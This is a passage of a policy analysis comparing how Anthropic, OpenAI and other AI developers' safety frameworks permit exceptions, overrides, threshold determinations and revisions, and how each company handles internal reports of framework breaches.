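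An adjustment under section 4.3 would therefore not release OpenAI from its other framework. But OpenAI also decides what is acceptable under that framework, and its analysis may draw on market research and lessons from other deployed models, so a competitor's unprotected model could still influence the result.

### Anthropic's clauses before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, made an exception for an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. A commercial rival with mediocre safeguards would not have met this description. If AI could help stop such a catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. It would consult government authorities and make its case publicly as far as possible.

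Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, had a competitor clause in a footnote. Under it, Anthropic could lower its own required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

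Anthropic's footnote was looser than OpenAI's later clause in two respects. Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a competitor would do, while OpenAI has to confirm that something has already happened. Anthropic also did not promise to remain more protective than the competitor. But it would have had to admit publicly how dangerous the whole situation had become, while OpenAI need only announce an adjustment.

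Outside the footnote, the rule in the version 2 policies was fairly strict. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that they were enough. The policy also included an interim arrangement for when safeguards were not ready in time, but this arrangement did not depend on competitors.

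### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.0 starts with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by the company's own safety roadmap and periodic risk reports. An appendix sets out "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

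*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Time, 2026) reports that under its new commitments, Anthropic would match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Version 3.0 changes when Anthropic needs an exception to deploy. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have equally capable models, none with adequate safeguards. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could not deploy by default. To go ahead, it would have had to conclude that a competitor had passed the threshold without adequate safeguards, or soon would, and then acknowledge the overall danger. Under version 3.0, the commitment to delay does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, so it has no exception to invoke or announce. An outsider would have to look for the reasoning behind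 the decision in Anthropic's risk reports.

The appendix is still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the main changes to the policy since the company's previous report. They concern two capability thresholds and the coverage, redaction and review of risk reports, not competitors.

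*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. According to InfoCom, Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. The company was evidently willing to slow down without its old pledge. But if these pauses were voluntary, Anthropic can end them whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company could point to a condition it had failed to meet.

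### Other developers

Google DeepMind made its whole framework partly conditional on what its competitors do. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* states that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations had similar ones, and that the company's own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This is vaguer than OpenAI's clause and lists no conditions.

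Google DeepMind let an internal governance body decide whether a model's safety case was adequate for general release. If a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aimed to share information with government authorities where appropriate. It did not promise a public announcement each time it relied on what competitors were doing.

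Three other developers took competitors into account in their capability thresholds. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) placed a model in its most serious category if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), assessors considered how much a model added to the tools and information already available, including models with public weights. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then approved the results. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) considered whether a model offered a material improvement over public research and existing tools.

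A moving baseline like this can have the same effect as a competitor clause. After a rival releases a dangerous model, an equally dangerous one adds less to what people can already do, so the next developer may determine that its model does not reach the threshold, in which case it has no exception to declare. OpenAI avoided this problem in biology by fixing its baseline at 2021. The Meta, Microsoft and Amazon documents date from February 2025, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

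### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

There is no clear public example of a developer using a competitor's release to justify its own under a safety framework. OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to do so with Astra, its first Critical model, but did not cite competitors' actions in its September 2026 account of the release. It argued instead that Astra's safeguards met the framework's normal test of sufficiently minimising the risk of severe harm. It had also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened those safeguards.

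Anthropic's position is less certain. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site. The activated part could be almost anything from stricter safeguards to a commitment about competitors, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for either.

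Developers could also take competitors' behaviour into account without the public knowing. OpenAI has to announce an adjustment under section 4.3, but not an ordinary Safety Advisory Group decision that gave weight to rivals' models. A developer with a moving baseline might not have to announce anything. We therefore can't infer much from the lack of known cases about how often competitors' releases have influenced decisions.

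### How small additions build up

Suppose a competitor releases a model without safeguards that has a 2.0 per cent chance of causing severe harm each year. Four other developers then release similar unprotected models, each adding 0.2 percentage points, which brings the total to 2.8 per cent. The numbers are invented, but this accumulation of small increases is the main worry about arguments from marginal risk.

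Each of the four developers can claim that its release makes little difference. The first raises the yearly risk of severe harm from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, an increase of a tenth. The last raises it from 2.6 to 2.8 per cent, an increase of a thirteenth. The same addition looks smaller when other developers have already raised the risk. But together the four releases raise it by 0.8 percentage points, or 40 per cent. If severe harm meant 10,000 deaths, that would be an average of 80 more deaths a year.

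OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would limit this, but perhaps not by much:

| What the four later developers do | Added by each | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0.20 points | 2.80% |
| Remove 5 per cent of the added risk | 0.19 points | 2.76% |
| Remove half of the added risk | 0.10 points | 2.40% |
| Remove 90 per cent of the added risk | 0.02 points | 2.08% |

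If all four developers had made OpenAI's promise to be more protective than the competitor, none could release without any safeguards, because that would only match the competitor. But a developer that had been removing 90 per cent of the risk could weaken its safeguards until they removed only 5 per cent and still keep the promise. OpenAI's other condition would prevent this only if 0.19 points counts as a meaningful increase in overall risk.

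If frameworks instead capped total risk at 2.5 per cent, two developers could release unprotected models after the competitor, but a third could not, because its model would raise the total to 2.6 per cent. Someone would need to add up the risk from every company's models, but no single developer has the information to do that well.

The example also assumes that the risks from each model add together, which they may not. The few people who want to cause mass harm might use whichever unprotected model they found first. Four more such models would then add almost no risk, and each developer's argument about marginal risk would be correct.

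But the same argument would then give developers little reason to restore safeguards. If five interchangeable models lacked them, a developer that restored its own would reduce the risk by almost nothing, because attackers could switch to the other four. If only one competitor's model had lacked safeguards, a government could have removed most of the 2.0 per cent by getting that competitor to withdraw it. This would not work if the competitor had published the weights, because it could not recall the copies. The case for a competitor clause is therefore strongest when the competitor's release is irreversible.

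### The argument over version 3.0

In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This goes further than the marginal-risk argument in the old footnote, that Anthropic would add little to a danger others had created.

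Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this impression. He thought the old requirements had helped make models more resistant to misuse but had created the wrong incentives for more demanding future safeguards.

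The 2024 footnote supports Karnofsky's point about the warning, since anyone who read it knew that the pledge had a limit. But it doesn't show that Anthropic gave up little in 2026. The footnote covered a specific situation and required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk, whereas the new commitment to delay depends on whether Anthropic's leaders think they are ahead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly before it broke the old commitment in practice. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), he argued that the company had still gone back on promises that people had relied on. He expected this to make it harder to trust Anthropic, and harder for labs and governments to coordinate. An agreement among companies to slow down together would make a unilateral pledge unnecessary, but companies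 will only agree to that if they believe each other's promises. If Mowshowitz is right, the change could make such an agreement less likely.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, told Time he had a different worry, that without fixed triggers danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. The invented figures above show how this could happen even if every developer judged its own contribution correctly.

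Techkoll reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, raised a more basic objection in November 2026, when they criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. From that point of view, it matters little whether Anthropic matches its competitors' safeguards, because the company is helping to drive the race it cites as a reason not to pause.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and Anthropic accepted a six-week delay that year. These pauses are some evidence that a leading developer can slow down alone. But they were short, and Anthropic's argument concerned a developer that might have to wait much longer for adequate safeguards while others carried on, which neither company has tried.

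OpenAI has proposed shared safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies do not lose ground to less cautious ones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. Companies would then have much less need for a competitor clause. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play.

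## What else lets a developer proceed without the safeguards it specified?

A developer that cannot cite a careless rival can still proceed by substituting a different safeguard, overruling advisers who object, deciding that the model has not reached the threshold, or rewriting the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI give these powers to offices, such as the chief executive or an advisory group. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to record the name of the person who used them.

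### Interim and equivalent safeguards

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, the company could use interim measures if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve these measures. The measures had to give the same assurance as the missing standard while being faster or simpler to set up. For example, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, use a weaker model for one subject, or move the weights to an isolated network that met the standard.

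If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the gap was in security, it had to delete the weights. It expected to need these steps rarely.

The chief executive and the officer judged for themselves whether an interim measure gave the same assurance. If it did, it would hardly be an exception, because it would protect the public just as well. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need approval from either. Anthropic set no deadline for replacing the interim measure, and the summary at the front of the policy used a looser test, that interim risk should fall to "acceptable levels". Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports on safeguards, but did not promise to publish the interim plan.

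Version 3.4 has no such procedure, but it allows substitute safeguards. Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people who have basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It may change the details as long as the protections stay at least as robust, and it commits to publishing updates in its Risk Reports (described below).

Anthropic also lets trusted users get exemptions from its ASL-3 classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Version 2.2 of its policy required Anthropic to set criteria for choosing these users and show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Such an exemption looks much like a waiver because it lifts a rule for one customer but not for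 others. However, the policy does not specify who approves each exemption or whether anyone keeps a list.

### Overruling the safety advisers

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and accepts any remaining risk. That person can also make a decision without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

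Some of this is sensible. Someone has to be responsible for the decision, and a committee that could delay indefinitely might delay an urgent step to protect the public. The leadership can also overrule the group to be more cautious. But OpenAI's chief executive can accept the risk over the advisers' objections, whereas a NASA manager now needs a Technical Authority's agreement.

OpenAI's commitment to document the group's reasoning does not cover the leadership's reasons for rejecting the group's advice. OpenAI could also keep its promise to publish its reasoning for a major deployment without mentioning that the group had objected. If the leadership acted without the group, there might be no recommendation on file. An employee could discover an override by asking for the summary of the group's recommendation and comparing it with what the company then did.

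The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. These powers are a real check on the chief executive, but OpenAI promises the committee only "visibility into processes". That may not include notice of every override, and the committee would struggle to delay a release over an objection it didn't know about.

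OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release. At each stage the company considers whether several layers of protection are sufficient in combination, so a strong layer could make up for a weak one. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope, but it may only mean that some decisions during research never reach the group.

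It is also unclear which staff now do the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together, so there is no equivalent group to overrule. Staff criticise the draft of each Risk Report, and the two executives must send this feedback to the board and the Trust with their decision. An objection at Anthropic is therefore more likely to reach the board in writing than one at OpenAI, although the executives do not have to answer it.

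### Shortened procedures

OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group to consider a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The group's chair then coordinates any immediate response with OpenAI's leadership.

OpenAI's fast track is meant for urgent dangers rather than launch deadlines, and it does not remove any required safeguard. Its weakness is that it might leave an incomplete record, because OpenAI does not specify which steps the group may shorten or whether it must complete them after the emergency. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also provided for internal emergency procedures, but its examples (pausing training, responding to stolen weights and restricting access to a model) all add protection.

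### Deciding that a threshold has not been reached

The rules for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold matter most when the evidence is unclear. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. The case went into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the report, then shared it with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

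Under version 3.4, Anthropic no longer has to treat a model as having crossed a threshold just because it is unsure. It discusses in its Risk Reports whether it believes the model has crossed one. For the threshold on automating AI research, it counts a model as having crossed only if it determines that specific conditions hold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it is unsure whether the model has. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes done so when it could not rule out a crossing, even without direct evidence, but it does not commit to continuing this cautious practice.

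Some models never receive a determination. Under version 2.2, Anthropic did not have to test a model further unless it was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed. This meant roughly a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but an updated or smaller version of an existing model may fall outside the framework. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. Wrongly treating a model as outside the framework could be harder to detect than a mistaken determination, because such a model does not need a Capabilities Report.

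### Changing the framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a proposed change and the leadership decides, as with a release. Anthropic's executives can therefore decide without the board that a safeguard is good enough for one model, but they need the board's approval to change the rule for all models. OpenAI's leadership can make both decisions unless the board intervenes.

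Developers vary in how much they explain in their changelogs. OpenAI listed twelve changes in its 2025 changelog. One removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks because, in OpenAI's view, the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and another gave safety drills a lower priority. Anthropic explained that version 2.2 stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders because few employees could steal a model, so in its view they did not affect the risk much. For version 3.0, a far larger change, Anthropic wrote only that it had comprehensively rewritten the policy, and linked to an explanation. It published marked-up comparisons for four smaller revisions but lists none for version 3.0. Without one, readers have to work out for themselves which requirements disappeared, though a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable.

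A revision to a framework can also settle whether a future model crosses a threshold, without mentioning any model. Under Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the threshold for automating AI research if AI doubles the pace of progress. In the company's example, normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI by nine in a year, so doubled progress would fit two years of growth into one and multiply it by 81.

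In July 2026, Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose that without AI's help the yearly multiple would have dropped from nine to three, and AI tools brought it back to nine. The tools would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row. But the threshold would not be met on this ground, because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without speeding up. That is a fair argument about what the threshold is for, but it also means that AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the stronger safeguards were required.

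Much of the framework that OpenAI is rewriting dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026). A developer that revises its rules as its models approach the thresholds has an incentive to relax the rules it is about to break. But OpenAI also knows more than it did in 2023, and its practices have become stricter in some respects. Its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

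### What goes into a Risk Report

Since February 2026, Anthropic has recorded its safety decisions mainly in Risk Reports. Each report covers all the company's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each release, but it must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

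In each report, Anthropic describes its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its practices differed, even temporarily, from those in the previous report. The report also covers missed goals from the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as firm commitments, but says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

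The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it, then send everything to the board and the Trust. Version 2.2 required them to share a decision to deploy before acting on it, but version 3.4 only requires them to share it promptly after approving the report. The board and the Trust must also approve the decision to proceed if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in it, and this is the only case in which the Trust can block a decision directly.

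The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the requirements, much as a Technical Authority is at NASA, but shares the final decision with the chief executive, who also runs the business. The officer also interprets the policy. Under version 2.2, if a passage was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the officer's or chief executive's judgement and aim to clarify the passage in the next version. Version 3.4 leaves interpretation to the officer but no longer includes the aim of clarifying such passages, so a lenient reading of a rule might never appear in the changelog.

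Anthropic can remove material from the public version of the report to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to meet legal obligations. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

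Outside review is required only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. Since version 3.2, which also gave it regular briefings, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. But such a review may be private, and the Trust has only a consultative role when Anthropic changes the policy.

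Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must have no close personal ties to its staff. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish criticism that contains no confidential information. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The executives will normally have made their decision by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board sees the report.

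In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to bring them in as outside assessors. Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

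Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will test claims about whether models try to subvert their developers. Anthropic's reviewers examine the company's case for going ahead, so they are better placed to notice when the company has explained away a missing safeguard.

OpenAI's internal counterpart to that case is the Safeguards Report, which must list any notable limitations in its evidence. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Those conditions are the nearest thing to an expiry clause in OpenAI's documents, although they depend on someone noticing that circumstances have changed.

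### How one missing control could pass

Suppose a model has crossed a biology threshold, but engineers can still reach one of the computers that store its weights with only a password. The developer has promised stronger login protection, which will take another six weeks to install, but it wants to release the model on Monday. The routes below would produce quite different documentation.

| Route | Who decides | What it leaves | Who can read it |
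|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measure (Anthropic, version 2.2) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Interim plan | Board and Trust |
| Other safeguards suffice (OpenAI) | Leadership, on the group's advice | Safeguards Report and the group's reasons | Leadership; board committee on request; employees in summary |
| Override (OpenAI) | Leadership | The group's objection, if it was consulted | The same people |
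| Model below threshold (OpenAI) | Leadership, on the group's advice | Capabilities Report | The same people |
| Revision | Anthropic's board or OpenAI's leadership | New text and changelog | Public |
| Change of practice (Anthropic, version 3.4) | Policy requires no separate approval | Entry in the next Risk Report, if noteworthy | Board, Trust, staff and, subject to redactions, the public |

Under version 2.2, engineers could move the weights to an isolated network and delete the copy on the vulnerable computer. The two executives would judge whether this protected the weights as well as the full standard would. Their plan would describe the missing login, so later readers could examine their judgement.

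At OpenAI, staff would note the password problem in the Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group might decide that monitoring and other barriers made up for it. OpenAI requires multi-factor authentication for models above the High threshold, but the rule is in an appendix the company describes as illustrative, so the group could argue it had some latitude. If the group took that view, the report would record the problem but treat the safeguards as sufficient.

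If the group objected instead, the leadership could still release the model on Monday. The file would contain the group's advice to wait, but perhaps no explanation of why the company went ahead. Sending the report through the fast track would not change who decides, but it would give the group less time to discover that the other barriers were weak.

The login requirement might not come up if the group found the model to be below the threshold. The Capabilities Report would then discuss the model's knowledge of biology, and the developer would not need a Safeguards Report. The developer could also revise the framework to remove the login requirement before Monday. The changelog would show that the requirement had been removed, but not that one of the developer's computers had failed to meet it.

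Under version 3.4, if Anthropic had already described the stronger login in a Risk Report, it would have to keep to that description or track the change and, if it was noteworthy, report it, normally in the next Risk Report. Each report may leave out up to the last 30 days before its publication, and the next may follow six months later, so a gap that opened just after one report's cut-off could stay out of the public record for about seven months. The developer would have fixed the login more than five months before that disclosure. Anthropic also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk, but it does not extend that promise to temporary changes.

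## How are breaches of a framework reported inside a company?

When a developer skips a required safeguard without using an exception clause or a waiver, an employee's noncompliance report may be the first written account of the breach. In their published rules for handling such reports, Anthropic promises an investigation and a written finding, while OpenAI promises only a review unless someone broke the rules on purpose.

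### Anthropic's procedure

Suppose that a framework requires a biology evaluation before every release. The team runs out of time, a manager releases the model on Tuesday anyway, and on Thursday an engineer looks for the results and finds none. Her complaint would go through the following stages under Anthropic's noncompliance policy of February 2026 and the governance rules in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy:

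1. The engineer can ask informally whether the missing evaluation is a violation. This does not open a case, so the only record may be the messages between her and the person she asked.
2. If she decides to make a formal report, she can send it by email or use an anonymous hotline. Her allegation is now in writing, and whoever receives it can read it.
3. Anthropic triages the report to decide how to handle it.
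4. The Responsible Scaling Officer or another leader investigates, and would probably look at test logs and release approvals.
5. Anthropic documents the report and its findings. If it confirms the breach, it must also take corrective action, such as running the evaluation late or restricting the model until the results are in.
6. The board hears about the report in a quarterly update, even if the investigation found no breach.
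7. If Anthropic confirms the breach and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It may also notify the public, but it does not have to.

Anthropic added the informal stage and more reporting channels in the February revision, and published the revised policy on 24 March. An informal question could save unnecessary work if the team had run the evaluation under another name. But if the engineer gets a wrong answer and drops the matter, there is no finding to correct, and the board probably won't hear about it.

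An investigator would also have to show that the evaluation was mandatory. The example assumes that it was, but version 3.4 of the policy does not list the evaluations Anthropic must run, because the company thinks it is too early to be that specific. A real report about a skipped test could therefore fail if the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, reads it as leaving the choice of tests to the company.

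Anthropic first published a noncompliance policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, described that version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own behaviour. Staff could report anonymously through a tool called NAVEX. The policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under unpublished policies.

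Sending reports to the officer was a weakness because the officer also approves releases. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

This is an improvement, but perhaps a small one. The board member does not have to be independent of management, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has served on the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy also contains no similar guarantee for a report about the chief executive alone.

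How soon the board hears depends on whether Anthropic considers the risk material, which is hard to judge when nobody has run the evaluation. Suppose the investigator orders the evaluation late and the model turns out to be harmless. Anthropic could conclude that there was no material risk and leave the matter for the quarterly update, perhaps three months away. But the manager didn't know the result on Tuesday, so the decision was just as risky whatever the evaluation later showed. Shuttle managers made a similar mistake when they were reassured that damaged seals had not yet failed.

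Few people besides the board are entitled to learn what happened. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Anthropic to tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust about breaches, or to share the findings with staff or the engineer who complained. The public would have to rely on Anthropic to disclose the breach voluntarily, as it did with some minor shortfalls in 2024.

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might notice that nobody investigated a report, but the review is not meant to assess whether an investigator reached the right conclusion. Anthropic does not commit to publishing the review.

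Exceptions to the noncompliance policy require a form, so Anthropic would have to put in writing any departure from the policy in handling the engineer's report. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no such form for skipping the evaluation she complained about.

### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI would handle the same complaint differently depending on whether the manager broke the rule deliberately. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats intentional violations of its policies on developing, testing or using AI as misconduct. It has a separate category, "AI Safety Concern", for problems such as noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

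OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and reports the findings to the appropriate manager. The person who complained normally gets an update within 30 days. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

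The process for a safety concern is lighter. OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts about whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The team may conclude that this is the case, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Compliance tracks each concern and tells the employee when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline and does not promise a written finding on whether it broke its framework. The policy also has no equivalent of Anthropic's quarterly update to the board.

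The skipped evaluation could fall into either category. If the manager knew that it was mandatory and released the model anyway, that looks like misconduct. If the manager forgot, or thought the evaluation was optional, it is probably only a safety concern. The engineer may not know which is true, and finding out would normally take an investigation. OpenAI does not explain how it chooses a route when the manager's intent is unclear.

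A reasonable argument for the lighter process is that many safety concerns are disagreements about evidence, and people might avoid difficult decisions if each one could lead to a misconduct inquiry. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. Those questions are sensible when the dispute is about whether a safeguard is strong enough, but less useful when the concern is that a team skipped an evaluation, which is a question of fact.

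OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) made staff responsible for reporting suspected misconduct. AIWI welcomed the later revision's new category for safety concerns and larger role for Compliance, which partly addressed its worry that the legal team had conflicts of interest. However, it could not tell whether the experts Compliance consults are OpenAI employees or outsiders.

For its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether their policies explicitly covered violations of their public safety frameworks. One answer option in the survey described a whistleblowing function that could investigate senior management on its own initiative and bring in outside experts without approval. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nor OpenAI's reporting policy promises that much independence.

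An engineer whose internal report has no effect may be able to go outside the company. OpenAI's staff can report to public authorities without telling the company first, and the law protects some of these disclosures. OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets in other circumstances. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, but this promise does not release anyone from a duty of confidentiality.

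### What other developers publish

In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. The public therefore could not tell whether these companies would treat a skipped evaluation as a reportable breach, or who would investigate it. The companies may have had good internal procedures, and may have published more since.

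At the time, none of the major AI developers regularly published data on the reports it received or their outcomes. AIWI rates companies on transparency and ranks publishing this data one level above publishing the policy. The rating does not measure the quality of a policy, so a company could score well by publishing figures that showed widespread retaliation.

Anthropic had gone slightly further than the others. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. AIWI notes that METR also received informal information from Anthropic about the use of Anthropic's reporting system. In its December policy, Anthropic committed to monitor compliance and conduct internal and external reviews. AIWI believed no other frontier developer had made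 this commitment publicly.

A year without any reports could mean that the company kept to its framework, or that staff were afraid to complain. AIWI suggests also tracking how many people report anonymously, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. A high proportion of anonymous reports, for example, might suggest that employees do not trust the company.

Employees would have reason to be cautious about reporting a breach internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme for financial misconduct. The whistleblower had first gone to the employer in 75 per cent of the programme's successful cases in 2021, and in 95 per cent of its documented retaliation cases. The second figure shows why a reporting channel needs to protect the people who use it, though it isn't evidence that internal reporting is especially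 dangerous, because employers can hardly punish people for complaints they don't know about.

### Reporting a breach and authorising one

Under a waiver procedure, a manager would need permission before releasing a model without the required test results, and an engineer who checked later would find either the results or the waiver.

An employee who files a noncompliance report alleges that somebody has broken a requirement, usually after the fact. A breach is reported only if a colleague notices it and is willing to complain. An employee who heard about a planned breach in time could report it before the release, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release while it investigates.

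An internal report can expose a breach that nobody authorised or admitted, which a file of waivers would not contain. But reports are not much help when the company has allowed itself an exception. If an employee complained that OpenAI's chief executive had overruled the Safety Advisory Group, Compliance could conclude that he had the authority to do so and close the case.

In 1985, an effective reporting channel might have exposed Marshall's failure to tell Level II about the launch constraint on the shuttle's booster seals. It probably would not have stopped Mulloy from waiving the constraint, since he had the authority to do so. Similarly, a developer could have an excellent channel for reporting breaches and still keep no usable record of its exceptions.

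### Whose name stays out of the record?

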